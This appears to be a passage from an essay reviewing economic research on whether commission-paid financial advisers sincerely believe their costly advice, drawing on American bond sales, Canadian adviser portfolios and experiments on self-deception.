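No two active funds are quite alike, so an adviser can always say that he prefers the manager of the one that pays him more. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, studied a product for which advisers can't use this defence. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2020), his data cover one-year "reverse convertible" bonds sold in the United States from 2008 to 2012. Such a bond pays a high fixed rate of interest, but if a certain company's share price falls far enough, the investor is repaid in that company's shares instead of cash. The bank that issues the bond pays the broker.

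Egan found cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical bonds on sale at the same time. Economists call the expensive version *dominated* because it costs more and is no better in any other respect. Brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the dominated bond, and customers bought more of it than of the cheap one. *Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan 2014), an earlier draft, puts the difference in commission at 1.12 percentage points, or $112 on a $10,000 sale.

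This is hard to reconcile with sincere belief. If the two bonds come from the same bank and depend on the same company's shares, but one pays 10% interest and the other 9%, a client who invests $10,000 gets $100 more from the first bond whatever happens to the share price. An adviser who recommends a fund charging 2.36% over one charging 0.2% can hope that a skilled manager will earn back the difference. The bonds have no manager, and no opinion about the company or the market can make the 9% bond the better choice. A broker who knew about both bonds, could sell either, and wanted the best for his client would sell the one that pays 10%.

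A broker who sells the 9% bond might still be honest. He may not know that the other bond exists, his firm may not offer it, or he may not have compared the terms. Customers go to a broker partly so that he will do the searching, but Egan's estimates suggest that the difficulty of searching is a major reason they overpay, and that brokers' incentives make the problem worse.

Ignorance also doesn't easily explain why the expensive bonds sold better, because brokers who overlooked bonds at random would miss the expensive version as often as the cheap one. The expensive version may have sold better because banks issued more of it. If not, either brokers knew about both versions and chose the larger fee, or the fee affected which bonds they learned about. A broker who starts with the best-paying bonds on his list and stops at the first one that looks good may sincerely recommend it. He is a pay-influenced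 believer who is mistaken about what else is for sale.

Sales figures alone can't distinguish a broker who believes in his advice from one who knows it is costly to the client. We would also need to know which bonds each broker had seen. *Brokers versus Retail Investors* can't settle this either, because its model assumes that brokers choose products to maximise their expected commissions.

Canadian funds allow a similar test because the same fund came in several versions. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero's *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an early draft of their Canadian study, argues that the no-load version was usually the best for the client. Yet the average client had only 2.4% of their money in no-load funds and 64.2% in back-end load funds.

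When advisers bought the same fund as a client, they chose the same version for themselves only 45% of the time, which suggests that they understood the differences between versions. Choosing differently isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because an adviser receives the commission on his own purchase, so a different version may be cheapest for him. A better defence than ignorance is that advisers often earned nothing on the no-load version, and clients have to pay for advice somehow. This defence is weaker for the bond brokers, who earned a fee on the cheap version too.

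### Trades in the month the exit charge ended

In the 2015 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues also looked for trades that helped only the adviser. They had records on 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients at three Canadian firms. Once the exit charge on a back-end load fund has run out, typically after seven years, the adviser can move the client to another fund without penalty and earn more by doing so.

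In an ordinary month, a client had a 1% to 2% chance of selling a given fund. For back-end load funds, that chance jumped in the eighty-fourth month, just as the exit charge ended. It did not jump for front-end load funds, which have no exit charge.

| | Sales when the charge ended | Sales at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Client bought another fund | 88.5% | 70.9% |
| If so, the new fund was of the same type | 87.6% | 37.5% |
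| If so, the new fund was also back-end load | 17.7% | 78.0% (before the charge ended) |

The researchers conclude that advisers moved clients between funds of the same type to benefit themselves, because a client who needed cash would not have bought another fund, and one who wanted a different mix of investments would have bought a different type. Most of the switches were into front-end load funds, which paid a higher trailing commission.

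On a holding that stays at C$50,000, that is C$500 a year instead of C$250. Over seven years, the adviser would receive C$3,500 if he waived the initial fee, as many did. Another back-end load fund would have paid him C$2,500 immediately and C$250 a year, or C$4,250 in total over the same period. So most of these advisers increased their income by less than they could have and spared the client another seven years of exit charges. The client might owe tax if he held the fund outside a retirement account, but otherwise the switch often cost him little directly.

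Some of these trades also have an innocent explanation. An adviser who had come to prefer a different Canadian share fund two years earlier would have waited for the exit charge to end before recommending it. The trade would then look suspicious, because he would have bought the same type of fund just as the charge ended. The sales records don't show how many advisers had been waiting for this reason.

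### How much pay explains beside belief

Linnainmaa and colleagues compared pay and belief as explanations for why some advisers' clients chased returns more than others'. Differences in how much advisers earned per dollar of client money explained only 0.4% of the variation. Adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 17.5% in the detailed results, although the draft's introduction gives 11.2%. For the share of money in active funds, the figure rose from 0.4% to 22.5%. Pay was more clearly linked to how often clients traded, but that link is hard to interpret because frequent trading itself generates commissions.

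The researchers conclude that beliefs matter more than conflicts of interest. But their test can detect only the effect of differences in pay. All the advisers worked in a commission system, and their clients had nearly 99% of their money in active funds. If commissions led every adviser to favour active funds, they would explain none of the differences between advisers. How an adviser earns his living may also influence his own habits.

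The Spanish study reached the opposite result. Clients held 4.9% more of a fund when their adviser's commission on it rose by 10%, but only 0.3% more when the adviser held 10% more of it himself. The studies disagree partly because their methods differ. Battiston and colleagues looked at changes over time, which leaves out the influence of an adviser who has always liked and recommended a fund. The Canadian study compared advisers with one another, so it misses any influence of pay that they all share. The Spanish result deserves more weight on whether pay changes what advisers sell, because the firm changed the pay and the clients' investments followed.

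## What advisers do with their own money

We can tell from sales records that a broker earned more by selling an expensive bond, but not whether he would have bought it himself. Brian Melzer, one of the economists behind the Canadian study, told the Tuck School of Business that advisers' own investments are one of the clearest tests of whether they do what they think is right. We can call it *matching conduct* when a professional chooses for himself what he recommends to others. The Canadian advisers are an unusually well-documented case.

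### The records of two Canadian dealers

Two mutual fund dealers gave Linnainmaa and colleagues the accounts and trades of 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers at these firms could sell any company's mutual funds but no individual shares, and they needed the client's agreement for every trade. Of the 4,407 advisers, 3,276 also kept savings of their own at their firm, so the researchers could compare what each of them bought with what his clients bought. A client could see his adviser's account only if the adviser chose to show it.

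Most of the advisers without an account were beginners. Only 44% of advisers who never had more than five clients kept savings at the firm, compared with 91% of those who had more than fifty. The comparison therefore covers most established advisers, but it may not cover all of their money. The median adviser's account held C$50,900, and an adviser could have owned index funds through another firm without the researchers knowing.

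Advisers were about as old as their clients, but they were richer and more often men. They were also far more confident, with 83% rating their own financial knowledge as high, compared with 5% of clients.

### Advisers' portfolios compared with their clients'

The expense ratios in this table come from the published article (2021), and the other figures come from the 2018 draft. (The draft's expense ratios were 2.43% and 2.36%.)

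| | Advisers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average expense ratio | 2.44% | 2.35% |
| Cost rank among funds of the same broad type (100 = most expensive) | 46 | 43 |
| Share in passive funds | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Rank of funds bought by past-year return (100 = best) | 63 | 60 |
| Yearly turnover, retirement accounts | 39% | 31% |
| Yearly turnover, ordinary accounts | 52% | 34% |
| Avoidable risk | 8.1% | 7.3% |

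Turnover counts both purchases and sales, so an adviser who moves a quarter of his savings from one fund to another has a turnover of 50%. Avoidable risk is the part of a portfolio's yearly ups and downs that does not come from the world share market and could have been removed by diversifying.

Advisers did slightly worse than their clients on every measure, by the usual standards of financial economics. They paid a little more, chased returns a little harder, traded more and diversified less. Only the difference in passive funds is small enough to be due to chance.

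Both cost ranks are below 50, which means that advisers and clients bought funds slightly cheaper than the typical Canadian fund of the same type. Their funds were still expensive compared with index funds, as nearly all Canadian funds were at the time.

The similarity in passive funds is also weaker evidence than it seems. Index funds made up only about 1.5% of the Canadian mutual fund market, so two Canadian investors picked at random would probably both have held active funds. More than half of the hundred largest fund families offered a passive option, so advisers could have bought one, but not doing so doesn't distinguish them from other Canadian investors.

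Funds that advisers bought only for themselves ranked about 5 points higher on past-year returns and 3 points higher on cost than funds that only clients bought, and they carried more avoidable risk. These purchases are more revealing because an adviser who privately knew his advice was poor should have bought cheaper and duller funds for himself.

### What advisers and clients earned

Both groups had a net alpha of about −3% a year, meaning they earned about three percentage points less than a passive portfolio with the same risk. Unlike the single-β model, the model behind this estimate also allows for returns investors could have earned passively by favouring, for example, small companies, recent winners or long-term bonds. The 2018 draft shows where the loss came from.

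| Alpha per year | Advisers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Before fees | −1.25% | −0.69% |
| After the expense ratio | −3.66% | −3.07% |
| After all other fees and commissions | −3.01% | −3.22% |

Before fees, neither the advisers' nor the clients' results differed reliably from zero, but the clients did reliably better than the advisers. The advisers caught up only because they received commissions on their own purchases, worth about two thirds of a percentage point a year. In the published article, Linnainmaa and colleagues estimate the final difference between the groups at −0.10 to +0.16 percentage points, depending on the model.

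The −3% is uncertain because fifteen years is a short time to measure investment performance. The draft's figures are compatible with a true client alpha from about −1.5% to −5%. The simplest model gives about −2.4% for both advisers and clients. All of these estimates are negative and put advisers' performance close to their clients'.

Linnainmaa and colleagues estimate that the recommended funds would still have trailed by about 2.3% a year if advisers had worked for nothing. They seem to have added back only the adviser's 78% share of the commission, so part of that 2.3% probably went to the dealer.

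Advisers held much the same expensive funds as their clients, and the commissions they got back covered only part of the cost. An adviser can defend a client's expensive fund by citing the planning and reassurance that come with it. That defence doesn't apply to his own account, because he doesn't need to pay anyone to plan his retirement or talk him out of selling in a crash.

### How much the adviser decides

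Clients and advisers could have similar averages without either group influencing the other, perhaps because they had read the same newspapers. The researchers therefore had to show that individual advisers affected what their own clients bought.

The researchers first tested how well they could predict a client's choices from what the firm knew about him, such as his age, income, risk tolerance and financial knowledge. These traits explained only 3.0% of the differences in how expensive clients' funds were for their type, and 1.0% of the differences in return chasing. Adding the identity of the client's adviser raised these figures to 22.4% and 16.5%. Clients of the same adviser invested alike, though most of the variation remained unexplained.

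Clients with high financial knowledge bought slightly more expensive funds than clients with low knowledge. The relationship is weak, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if advisers mainly saved their worst products for naive clients.

But clients also choose their advisers. A client who prefers investments that did well last year may look for an adviser who prefers them too, and the adviser's identity would then seem to explain a preference the client already had.

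### Clients whose adviser died, retired or left

To deal with this problem, the researchers looked only at clients who had to change advisers, since those who chose to switch may have changed their minds about investing.

Suppose a client has been buying expensive funds, and his adviser retires. The new adviser's other clients buy cheap ones. If the expensive funds reflected the client's own taste, he should go on buying them. If they were the old adviser's idea, his new purchases should become cheaper. With thousands of such moves, the researchers could estimate a model of the form

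$$y_{ia} = c_i + \mu_a + \varepsilon_{ia}$$

where *y* is, say, the cost rank of the funds that client *i* buys while working with adviser *a*. The term *c* is everything lasting about the client, including tastes that no form records, and μ is what the adviser adds for all his clients.

Clients rarely chose their replacement adviser. Advisers who left usually handed over all their clients together. About 85% of these clients stayed with the dealer, and 87% of those who stayed got the same new adviser as the rest of their group.

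The table gives the share of the differences in behaviour that each version of the model explains.

| | Client only | Adviser only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of active funds | 8.8% | 34.1% | 49.0% |
| Return chasing | 5.1% | 19.7% | 29.1% |
| Turnover | 7.2% | 13.9% | 21.9% |
| Cost rank of funds | 30.7% | 29.3% | 47.9% |
| Avoidable risk | 44.6% | 26.1% | 63.8% |

Advisers mattered more than clients for the use of active funds, return chasing and turnover. The two mattered about equally for cost, and clients mattered more for avoidable risk. The result for risk may partly reflect inertia, because the researchers measured avoidable risk from all of a client's holdings, including funds bought under a previous adviser. They measured cost, return chasing and the use of active funds from new purchases.

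This is the study's best evidence that advisers cause their clients' choices, because it controls for any lasting preference that led a client to a like-minded adviser. It can't control for a preference that changed around the time of the move, but there is no obvious reason why an adviser's death or retirement should change what his clients want.

### The same fund in the same month

The researchers then looked at individual trades. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, the probability that at least one of his clients also bought it for the first time in the same month was 0.45. When they replaced his clients with those of a randomly chosen adviser, the probability never exceeded 0.04. A favourable news story or a new rating is unlikely to explain this gap, because it would send other advisers' clients to the same fund too.

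The 0.45 is the probability that at least one of an adviser's clients made a matching purchase, not the share of clients who did. The average adviser had about 110 clients, but large client lists don't explain the result, because the probability was similar for advisers with ten clients or fewer.

Displaced clients provide a check here too. Before the change, slightly more than 5% of a client's purchases fell within a month of his old adviser's purchase of the same fund, and about 1% fell within a month of such a purchase by his future adviser. After the change, the overlap with the new adviser more than quadrupled, to nearly the earlier level with the old adviser.

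The overlap looks very different depending on whose purchases we count. (These figures leave out automatic savings plans.)

| | Advisers' purchases | Clients' purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The other side bought the fund in the same month | 43.7% | 4.3% |
| The other side already held it | 36.6% | 23.3% |
| Neither | 19.7% | 72.5% |

Advisers mostly bought funds that they also sold, but they sold many funds that they did not own, partly because the average adviser held about nine funds and served clients with different needs. The funds that only clients bought had nearly the same costs, past returns and avoidable risk as those that advisers and clients both bought. This suggests that advisers were not buying a few decent funds alongside their clients to hide that the other funds they sold were worse.

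An adviser's general habits also predicted those of his clients. If one adviser's own purchases ranked 10 points higher on past-year returns than another's, his clients' purchases ranked about 2.4 points higher, after allowing for differences between the clients. In the published article, Linnainmaa and colleagues report correlations between advisers' and clients' behaviour of 0.12 to 0.31. These relationships are clear but modest, so many advisers may have had clients who invested quite differently from them.

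### Clients of the best and worst investors

Because advisers passed their habits on, clients' results depended on whom they happened to have. According to Alpha Architect's summary of the published article by Linnainmaa and colleagues, clients of the tenth of advisers with the worst personal returns earned 1.7 percentage points a year less than clients of the tenth with the best. On C$50,000, that is C$850 a year. Clients of the advisers with the most expensive personal portfolios paid 0.26 points more in yearly fees than clients of those with the cheapest. (The 2018 draft's conclusion says 0.36, but its results section also has 0.26.)

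The 1.7-point gap does not show that a client could gain that much by asking to see his adviser's returns, because the researchers ranked advisers by their results over the same years in which they measured the clients' results. If an adviser and his clients all owned a gold fund during a gold boom, he would rank near the top and their returns would be high too, whether or not he had any skill. In the draft, nearly all of the gap existed before fees, so it came from which funds did well rather than from what they cost. Even the clients of the best group of advisers trailed the passive benchmark after fees.

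The difference in fees is smaller but more useful to a client, who can look up a fund's expense ratio before buying it. Risk followed a similar pattern. Clients of the best-diversified advisers had avoidable risk of 5.2% a year, compared with 8.4% for clients of the worst-diversified.

Advisers who bought costly or poorly diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than other advisers. Previtero and Xing (2025), in *Beyond Performance*, offer an explanation favourable to advisers. Using similar data from two Canadian dealers, they found that an adviser's revenue depended mainly on how many investment plans, such as retirement or education accounts, his clients had, and not significantly on investment performance. Only 8.8% of clients left each year, which implies an average stay of about eleven years. They argue that clients learn over time whether an adviser's planning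 is good, and that those who stay and invest more must value it.

That may be right, but people also stay with advisers out of habit, or because they have never compared their returns with an index. An extra account can help the client, and it gives the adviser another place to sell funds. Previtero and Xing do not settle whether the planning is worth its price. For the median client, who has C$23,500 invested, they calculate that an extra percentage point in fees costs C$235 a year, or about 6.4 hours of work at the average Canadian wage.

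### When the adviser's portfolio doesn't suit the client

An adviser who recommends exactly the investments he owns can still serve clients badly, because he may be younger than they are or less afraid of losses. In the two-dealer data, 42% of advisers reported a high tolerance for risk, compared with 12% of clients.

Foerster and colleagues studied this with records from four firms, covering more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017, but the figures here are from the 2014 working paper. How much risk clients took depended heavily on their adviser. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share of a client's portfolio in risky assets by 20 percentage points. If two otherwise identical clients had C$50,000 each, one might have C$30,000 in shares and the other C$40,000. The same move changed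 the proportion of a client's share investments that was Canadian by 32 points.

Advisers tailored portfolios to some extent. The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% in shares and the most tolerant about 80%. But age made little difference. The proportion in shares peaked at 75% before age 40 and fell by only 5 to 10 points as retirement approached, so older clients took much more risk than they would have in a lifecycle fund. Self-employed clients held slightly more in shares than others, although their incomes were less secure.

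The best predictor of the risk in a client's portfolio was how much risk the adviser took with his own money. The adviser's own preference for Canadian shares was also the best predictor of his clients' preference for them. Foerster and colleagues suggest that an adviser treats his clients as though they shared his tastes and beliefs.

This result alone is weak evidence of advisers' motives. An adviser and his client might both have 80% in shares, while the adviser uses cheap index funds and the client pays for active ones. Linnainmaa and colleagues make this point about the earlier work, so they also compared costs, trading and individual funds.

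### Evidence from the United States and Spain

Tomas Dvorak (2015) made a related comparison in the United States, between the retirement plans that consultants helped client companies design and the plans the consultants offered their own employees. According to a 2015 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues, he found that the plans overlapped a great deal, but the funds found only in the clients' plans were more expensive. In Canada, the funds that only clients bought cost no more than the shared ones, while the funds that only advisers bought cost more. The American consultants therefore look more self-serving than the Canadian advisers, although a consulting firm's own plan may also differ from a client's for reasons such as size.

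Clients in the Spanish study by Battiston and colleagues hardly followed their advisers' own purchases, a result further from the Canadian one. But those advisers all sold one company's own funds, so they had fewer chances to recommend something they had found for themselves than the Canadian advisers, who could choose among some 3,000 funds.

### How far two firms can speak for the trade

The two dealers handled just under C$20 billion, about 5% of the money at Canadian mutual fund dealers. Mutual fund dealers held 55% of the household money that Canadians invested with advice, so the study covers roughly 3% of that money. The estimates are precise for these two firms because the data cover nearly half a million clients, but both firms volunteered their data, and the results may not apply to other dealers.

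Some signs suggest that these advisers were typical. Their clients paid about the Canadian average of 2.41%, and Linnainmaa and colleagues know of no reason why conflicts of interest should have been weaker for them than for other advisers. But they were more like franchisees than employees, since they drew no salary and could recommend any company's funds. A bank employee with a sales target and a short list of in-house products might well sell things he would never buy. We can infer even less from these results about American stockbrokers or Indian insurance agents.

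When nearly everyone in Canada held active funds, an adviser could hold them too without believing strongly in them. Passive funds have since become much more common, so an adviser who avoids them today is making a more deliberate choice.

The industry helped pay for the research. Previtero disclosed in the published article that five financial institutions gave his former university data and C$55,000 in research support. Linnainmaa stated that no outside party had a right to review the work. The industry might welcome the finding that commissions are less to blame than critics think, but it is unlikely to welcome the finding that its advisers invest badly.

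Linnainmaa and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest may be decisive for some advisers, even though many invest like their clients. If nine in ten advisers bought the same funds they sold and the tenth avoided the funds he sold, the averages would look much as they do.

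## Whether advisers' own portfolios reveal their beliefs

An adviser who puts his savings into the funds he recommends probably thinks they are good funds, but he could have other reasons for buying them. Linnainmaa and colleagues consider two. He may own a fund only to persuade clients to buy it (*window dressing*). Or he may buy it to relieve the discomfort of recommending one thing and doing another, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance.

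Many of these advisers could have held costly funds just for show at little expense. The median adviser had C$50,900 in his own account and looked after about C$2.5 million of clients' money. After the commission he got back, a typical active fund cost him about 1.6% a year more than a 0.2% index fund, or roughly C$800. In their 2015 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues put the median trailing commission at 0.56% a year, which is about C$14,000 on C$2.5 million. The adviser would keep C$11,000 of that, so owning the funds paid for itself if it saved him from losing even 8% of his clients' business. He could have avoided the expense by buying index funds and lying about it, but the researchers note that lying might have got him into legal trouble.

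Linnainmaa said in a podcast interview, Rational Reminder's *Episode 278*, that he had expected little window dressing because clients could not normally see their adviser's account. This argument is only partly convincing, because an adviser can tell a client "I own this one myself" without showing the account. The researchers therefore ran four tests.

### Advisers who left the trade

An adviser who buys costly funds only to impress clients should stop buying them once he has no clients. More than 400 advisers in the data stopped advising, and nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old firm. Linnainmaa and colleagues compared their investments before and after they stopped.

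| | While advising | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of funds bought by past-year return (100 = best) | 63 | 58 |
| Share of purchases in passive funds | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Cost rank of funds bought, among funds of the same type | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Average expense ratio of funds bought | 2.47% | 2.33% |
| Avoidable risk | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Yearly turnover | 35% | 53% |

The former advisers chased returns a little less and diversified a little better, but they kept buying active funds. Their average expense ratio fell because they moved toward bond funds, which are cheaper, but the funds they bought cost as much as before relative to others of the same type. In the 2015 draft, which used a larger group of advisers, the passive share rose from 1% to 3.2% and the cost rank rose from 46 to 53. The estimates differ between drafts, but in both, few former advisers switched to cheap funds.

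Some advisers may have kept old funds out of laziness, or because selling early meant paying an exit charge. Neither reason can explain the first four rows of the table, which count only new purchases. Those rows cover just 168 to 195 people, but that is enough to rule out a large change. The cost rank probably moved by no more than 3 points in either direction.

A more serious problem is that the researchers could follow only the former advisers who kept their accounts at their old firms. One who had never believed in his funds could have moved his money to a discount broker. The advisers who quit were also unlikely to be the most successful salesmen. In a typical year, about 19% of advisers with five or fewer clients quit, compared with about 1% of those with more than a hundred. And a former adviser who stayed with his old firm presumably became the client of another adviser there, perhaps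 a friend, who still earned commissions.

The test is good evidence against window dressing, but it doesn't show where the advisers' beliefs came from. Someone who came to believe in active funds because he made his living from them may still believe in them after the commissions stop. Cognitive dissonance could also have produced the beliefs. An adviser who bought the funds despite his doubts, only to feel less of a hypocrite, could stop after leaving, but one who eased his discomfort by convincing himself that the funds were good would keep buying them.

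### Advisers with more of their own money at stake

Window dressing costs an adviser more when he has more savings of his own, and it earns him more when he has more client money. It should therefore be less common among advisers whose own accounts are large relative to their clients'. Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers by this ratio and found that those with relatively large accounts invested more like their clients.

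Suppose one adviser buys funds that rank 10 points higher on past-year returns than another adviser's. If both have among the smallest relative accounts, the first adviser's clients will typically buy funds that rank 1.1 points higher than the second's clients do. If both have among the largest, the difference is 3.6 points (the reported coefficients are 0.11 and 0.36). The results for cost rank were similar. The estimates for turnover and the use of active funds pointed the same way but could have been due to chance.

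Random error could also explain this pattern. An adviser with a small account probably makes few purchases, and a few purchases are a poor guide to his habits. This weakens the measured link between his habits and his clients', even if the true link is as strong as for other advisers. An adviser can also rank high on this ratio because he has hardly any clients, and a beginner's first clients may be friends and relatives who would have invested like him anyway. The test shows no sign of window dressing, but it could easily have missed a moderate amount.

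### What advisers would have earned by copying their clients

An adviser who buys poor funds only to impress his clients has no reason to buy poor funds that none of them own. So the funds that he owns and his clients don't should do better than the ones he shares with them, and his whole portfolio should do no worse than theirs.

Advisers' net alpha on their own portfolios, including the commissions they got back, was −3.01% a year. If each adviser had held an exact copy of his clients' combined portfolio and collected the commissions on it, their net alpha would have been −2.26%. Copying their clients would have earned advisers about 0.75 percentage points more a year, or C$380 on the median account. With simpler risk models, the gain is about one percentage point.

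This result counts against the idea that advisers sell bad funds while quietly owning good ones. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that an adviser thinks the funds he sells are bad but has foolish ideas about which funds are good. Before commissions, advisers' funds trailed their clients' by 0.60 percentage points a year, and only about 0.04 points of that came from higher fees. The rest came from choosing types of fund, and particular funds within each type, that did badly, which no adviser could have been sure of beforehand.

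The funds advisers bought are therefore better evidence of their beliefs than what they earned. Even when they bought funds that none of their clients owned, they chose more expensive funds than their clients did, and fewer than 2% of these purchases were index funds.

### Habits at the start of a career

If firms train advisers to believe in whatever pays commission, or advisers pick up that belief on the job, advisers' own investments should change after they start work. Linnainmaa and colleagues could check this for up to 211 advisers who had been clients of the firm before they began advising.

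These advisers bought similar funds before and after they started the job. The funds differed by 3.3 points in past-year return rank and 1.6 points in cost rank, and both differences could be due to chance. The researchers also followed new advisers for up to ten years and found no trend in return chasing, cost or diversification. They conclude that firms may select people who favour active funds but don't seem to create the preference.

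One difference was statistically significant, but the draft is inconsistent about its direction. In the text, the researchers describe a fall of 0.13 percentage points in the average expense ratio when people became advisers, but according to the column headings in their table, it rose from 2.39% to 2.52%. We'd expect a rise if the job had some influence, especially since expense ratios fell by about as much among those who left. Even then, the influence would be small compared with the gap between any of these figures and the cost of an index fund.

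The larger weakness is that these people had already been customers of a dealer whose advisers lived on commissions, and some may have worked there as clerks. Since advisers strongly influence what their clients buy, a future adviser could have learned to like active funds from his own adviser. If so, he would have had no reason to change how he invested when he took the job. People who had invested entirely on their own before joining would make a better comparison.

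### Commission on an adviser's own purchases

A working adviser collects commission on his own purchases, which gives him a discount. If he puts C$50,000 into a back-end load fund, he gets about C$1,950 upfront, after his firm's share, and then about C$195 a year. If he chooses the front-end load version, he pays no initial fee, since he would only be paying himself, and keeps about C$390 a year.

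Advisers seem to have taken this into account. According to the 2015 draft, they held 44% of their own money in front-end load funds, compared with 29% for clients. They held a smaller share than clients did in back-end load funds, which made up most of the clients' portfolios.

Because of the discount, an adviser can believe a fund is a good investment for himself and still know that it is a bad deal for his client. Suppose he can buy either a typical active fund or an index fund that costs 0.2% and pays him nothing. The active fund charges him 2.44%, but commissions, net of other charges, gave advisers back 0.66 points on average, so it costs him 1.78%. He should buy it if he expects its manager to beat the index by more than about 1.6 points a year before fees. His client pays 2.35% and gets nothing back, so the manager has to beat the index by more than 2.15 points for the client to benefit.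 An adviser who expects a margin of 1.8 points would therefore be right to buy the fund for himself. He would also know that the client was likely to do worse than in the index fund, unless he counted his own advice as part of what the client was paying for.

Few advisers' views can have fallen between those two figures. Anyone who expects a manager to outperform by 1.6 percentage points a year is already very optimistic about active funds. Former advisers also kept buying such funds after they had presumably lost the discount. So commission on their own purchases makes it cheaper for advisers to invest as they tell clients to, but it probably doesn't explain most of why they do.

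The advisers without an account at their firm are a more serious concern, although most were beginners. An adviser who thought little of the funds he sold would have reason to invest elsewhere, so such advisers may be more common in this group than among those with accounts. Even the advisers with accounts may have had a good deal of money outside them. Seventy-seven percent reported a net worth of more than C$200,000, about four times the median account, though much of this could have been the value of their homes.

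### How commissions can select sincere sellers

Even if every adviser were sincere, commissions could still be the reason clients get costly advice. In the April 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that people who believe in active management are more likely to become advisers than people who think the market is hard to beat. Advisers must then live on their commissions, and index funds pay the least.

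Suppose a hundred believers in active funds and a hundred sceptics become advisers on the same day. Each year 5% of the remaining believers and 20% of the remaining sceptics quit because they can't make a living. After ten years about 60 believers and 11 sceptics are left, so roughly 85% of the advisers believe in active funds. None of them has lied to a client or changed their mind. The rates are invented, but a modest difference in income could produce similar ones.

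Firms can speed up the process by hiring advisers who already believe in the costly advice. The conflict of interest is then between the firm and its clients, because the firm profits from its advisers' honest mistakes. Linnainmaa and colleagues doubt that the two dealers they studied did this.

The researchers also looked for signs that the dealers had persuaded their advisers to buy and sell particular funds. In the November 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues report that a client's personal traits explained 1.0% of return chasing, and that adding his dealer raised this only to 1.1%. Adding his adviser raised it far more. One dealer is therefore unlikely to have pushed return chasing much harder than the other. But there were only two dealers, and both relied on commissions. If both had encouraged active funds equally, comparing them would have shown no difference.

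Competition may not drive out advisers whose clients do badly. The 2015 draft compares the advice business with an economic model of a market for quacks, in which patients choose doctors based on anecdotes and so fail to reward the better ones. Clients who can't tell good advice from bad may judge advisers by how convinced they seem, which gives an advantage to advisers who believe what they say.

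### Whether advice would improve without commissions

Linnainmaa and colleagues argue in the 2018 draft that advisers with mistaken beliefs already treat their clients as they treat themselves, so "aligning their interests would not change their behavior." In the introduction to the published article, they predict only that ending conflicts of interest may lower the cost of advice by less than policymakers hope.

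The stronger claim is right about an adviser whose belief doesn't depend on how he is paid. It may also be roughly right in the short run about an adviser whose pay influences his belief, because he would need time to change his mind.

But the argument relies on an adviser's own account to show what he would do without commissions, and he earned commissions on that account too. He had also spent his working life among people who sold active funds. His purchases therefore can't show what he would have come to believe under a different system.

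A ban could also improve advice without changing anyone's beliefs, by changing who stays in the business. In the example of the two hundred beginners, if index funds and active funds paid advisers the same, and sceptics no longer gave up faster than believers, half of the advisers left after ten years would be sceptics, instead of 15%. Clients would then be more likely to meet someone who recommended index funds, even if existing advisers never changed their advice.

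An adviser who sincerely prefers active funds does not have a sincere opinion about every decision he makes for a client, such as which version of a fund to choose or when to switch. The trades that Canadian advisers made just as exit charges ended are hard to attribute to a belief in active management, and flat pay would remove one motive for them. The Spanish advisers who moved clients' new money when their commissions changed were also responding to pay in some way, whatever they thought of active funds. If clients were billed separately for advice, some might look for a cheaper adviser even if the recommendations stayed the same.

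So the portfolios support the narrower claim that banning commissions would probably not make most existing advisers give up active funds immediately. In their April 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues describe mistaken beliefs as an explanation that need not exclude conflicts of interest. In the Rational Reminder interview, Linnainmaa said that some advisers undoubtedly exploit the system, though he didn't think they accounted for the broad patterns. When asked what regulators should do about advisers' beliefs, he said the study took no position.

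In the 2018 draft, the researchers suggest educating advisers better, or using licensing rules to screen out those with mistaken beliefs. They caution that such rules would require regulators to define good advice, which would limit investors' choices, and that stricter entry requirements could make advisers scarcer and more expensive. In the 2015 draft, they favoured telling clients what they pay and how their investments compare with passive ones.

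Education may not work either. In the interview, Linnainmaa described an experiment in which people learned to pick the cheapest credit card. They did much better immediately afterwards, but a few weeks later they made the same mistakes again. Advisers handle funds every day, so they would have more chances than these ordinary consumers to practise what they had learned. But as long as they lived on commissions, they would also have more reason to resist it.

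## Experiments in which pay changes what advisers choose for themselves

The Canadian records can't show what an adviser would have bought if he had never earned a commission. Experimenters can get closer to an answer because they decide who gets a commission and when he hears about it. They recruit people to act as advisers and record what these people recommend to clients, believe about the products, and in some cases choose for themselves.

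### Learning about the commission before or after judging

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission that depended on their choice. Some advisers learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others learned about it after evaluating them privately.

Advisers in both groups knew about the commission by the time they made their recommendation. The timing shouldn't matter to a knowing seller, who will recommend the paid investment either way, but it matters to someone who wants the commission and also wants to think of himself as honest. Suppose one investment is safe and the other is a gamble with a higher average payoff. If he hears about the commission first, he can focus on the higher average when the commission is on the gamble, and on the risk when it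 is on the safe investment. If he learns that the commission is on the gamble after he has decided that the safe investment is better, he has to go against his own judgement to earn it.

Advisers who learned about the commission first gave more biased advice. The timing also affected what they believed about the investments and which one they preferred, so these advisers fit the description of pay-influenced believers. Gneezy and colleagues attribute the result to self-deception, which lets advisers give biased advice and still see themselves as ethical.

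The researchers also varied how easily advisers could justify recommending the investment that paid them a commission. Biased advice persisted when they had only a minimal justification but disappeared when they had none. Advisers who care only about the commission don't need a justification, so they can't explain much of the bias. The result is weaker evidence against the possibility that advisers knowingly do clients small or doubtful harm but stop when the harm is obvious, because removing every justification also makes the harm obvious.

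The American bond brokers seem to contradict this result, since they had no good argument for the expensive versions of the bonds they sold. But advisers in the experiment had both investments in front of them, whereas a broker could avoid looking for the cheaper bond, which gave him an excuse the advisers didn't have. Brokers may also have had fewer scruples than the experiment's participants, or more money at stake.

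Active funds are much easier to justify than those bonds, because an adviser will always find some fund that beat its index. If self-deception depends on having a justification, it should be easier for fund advisers.

### Advisers who had to choose again without the bonus

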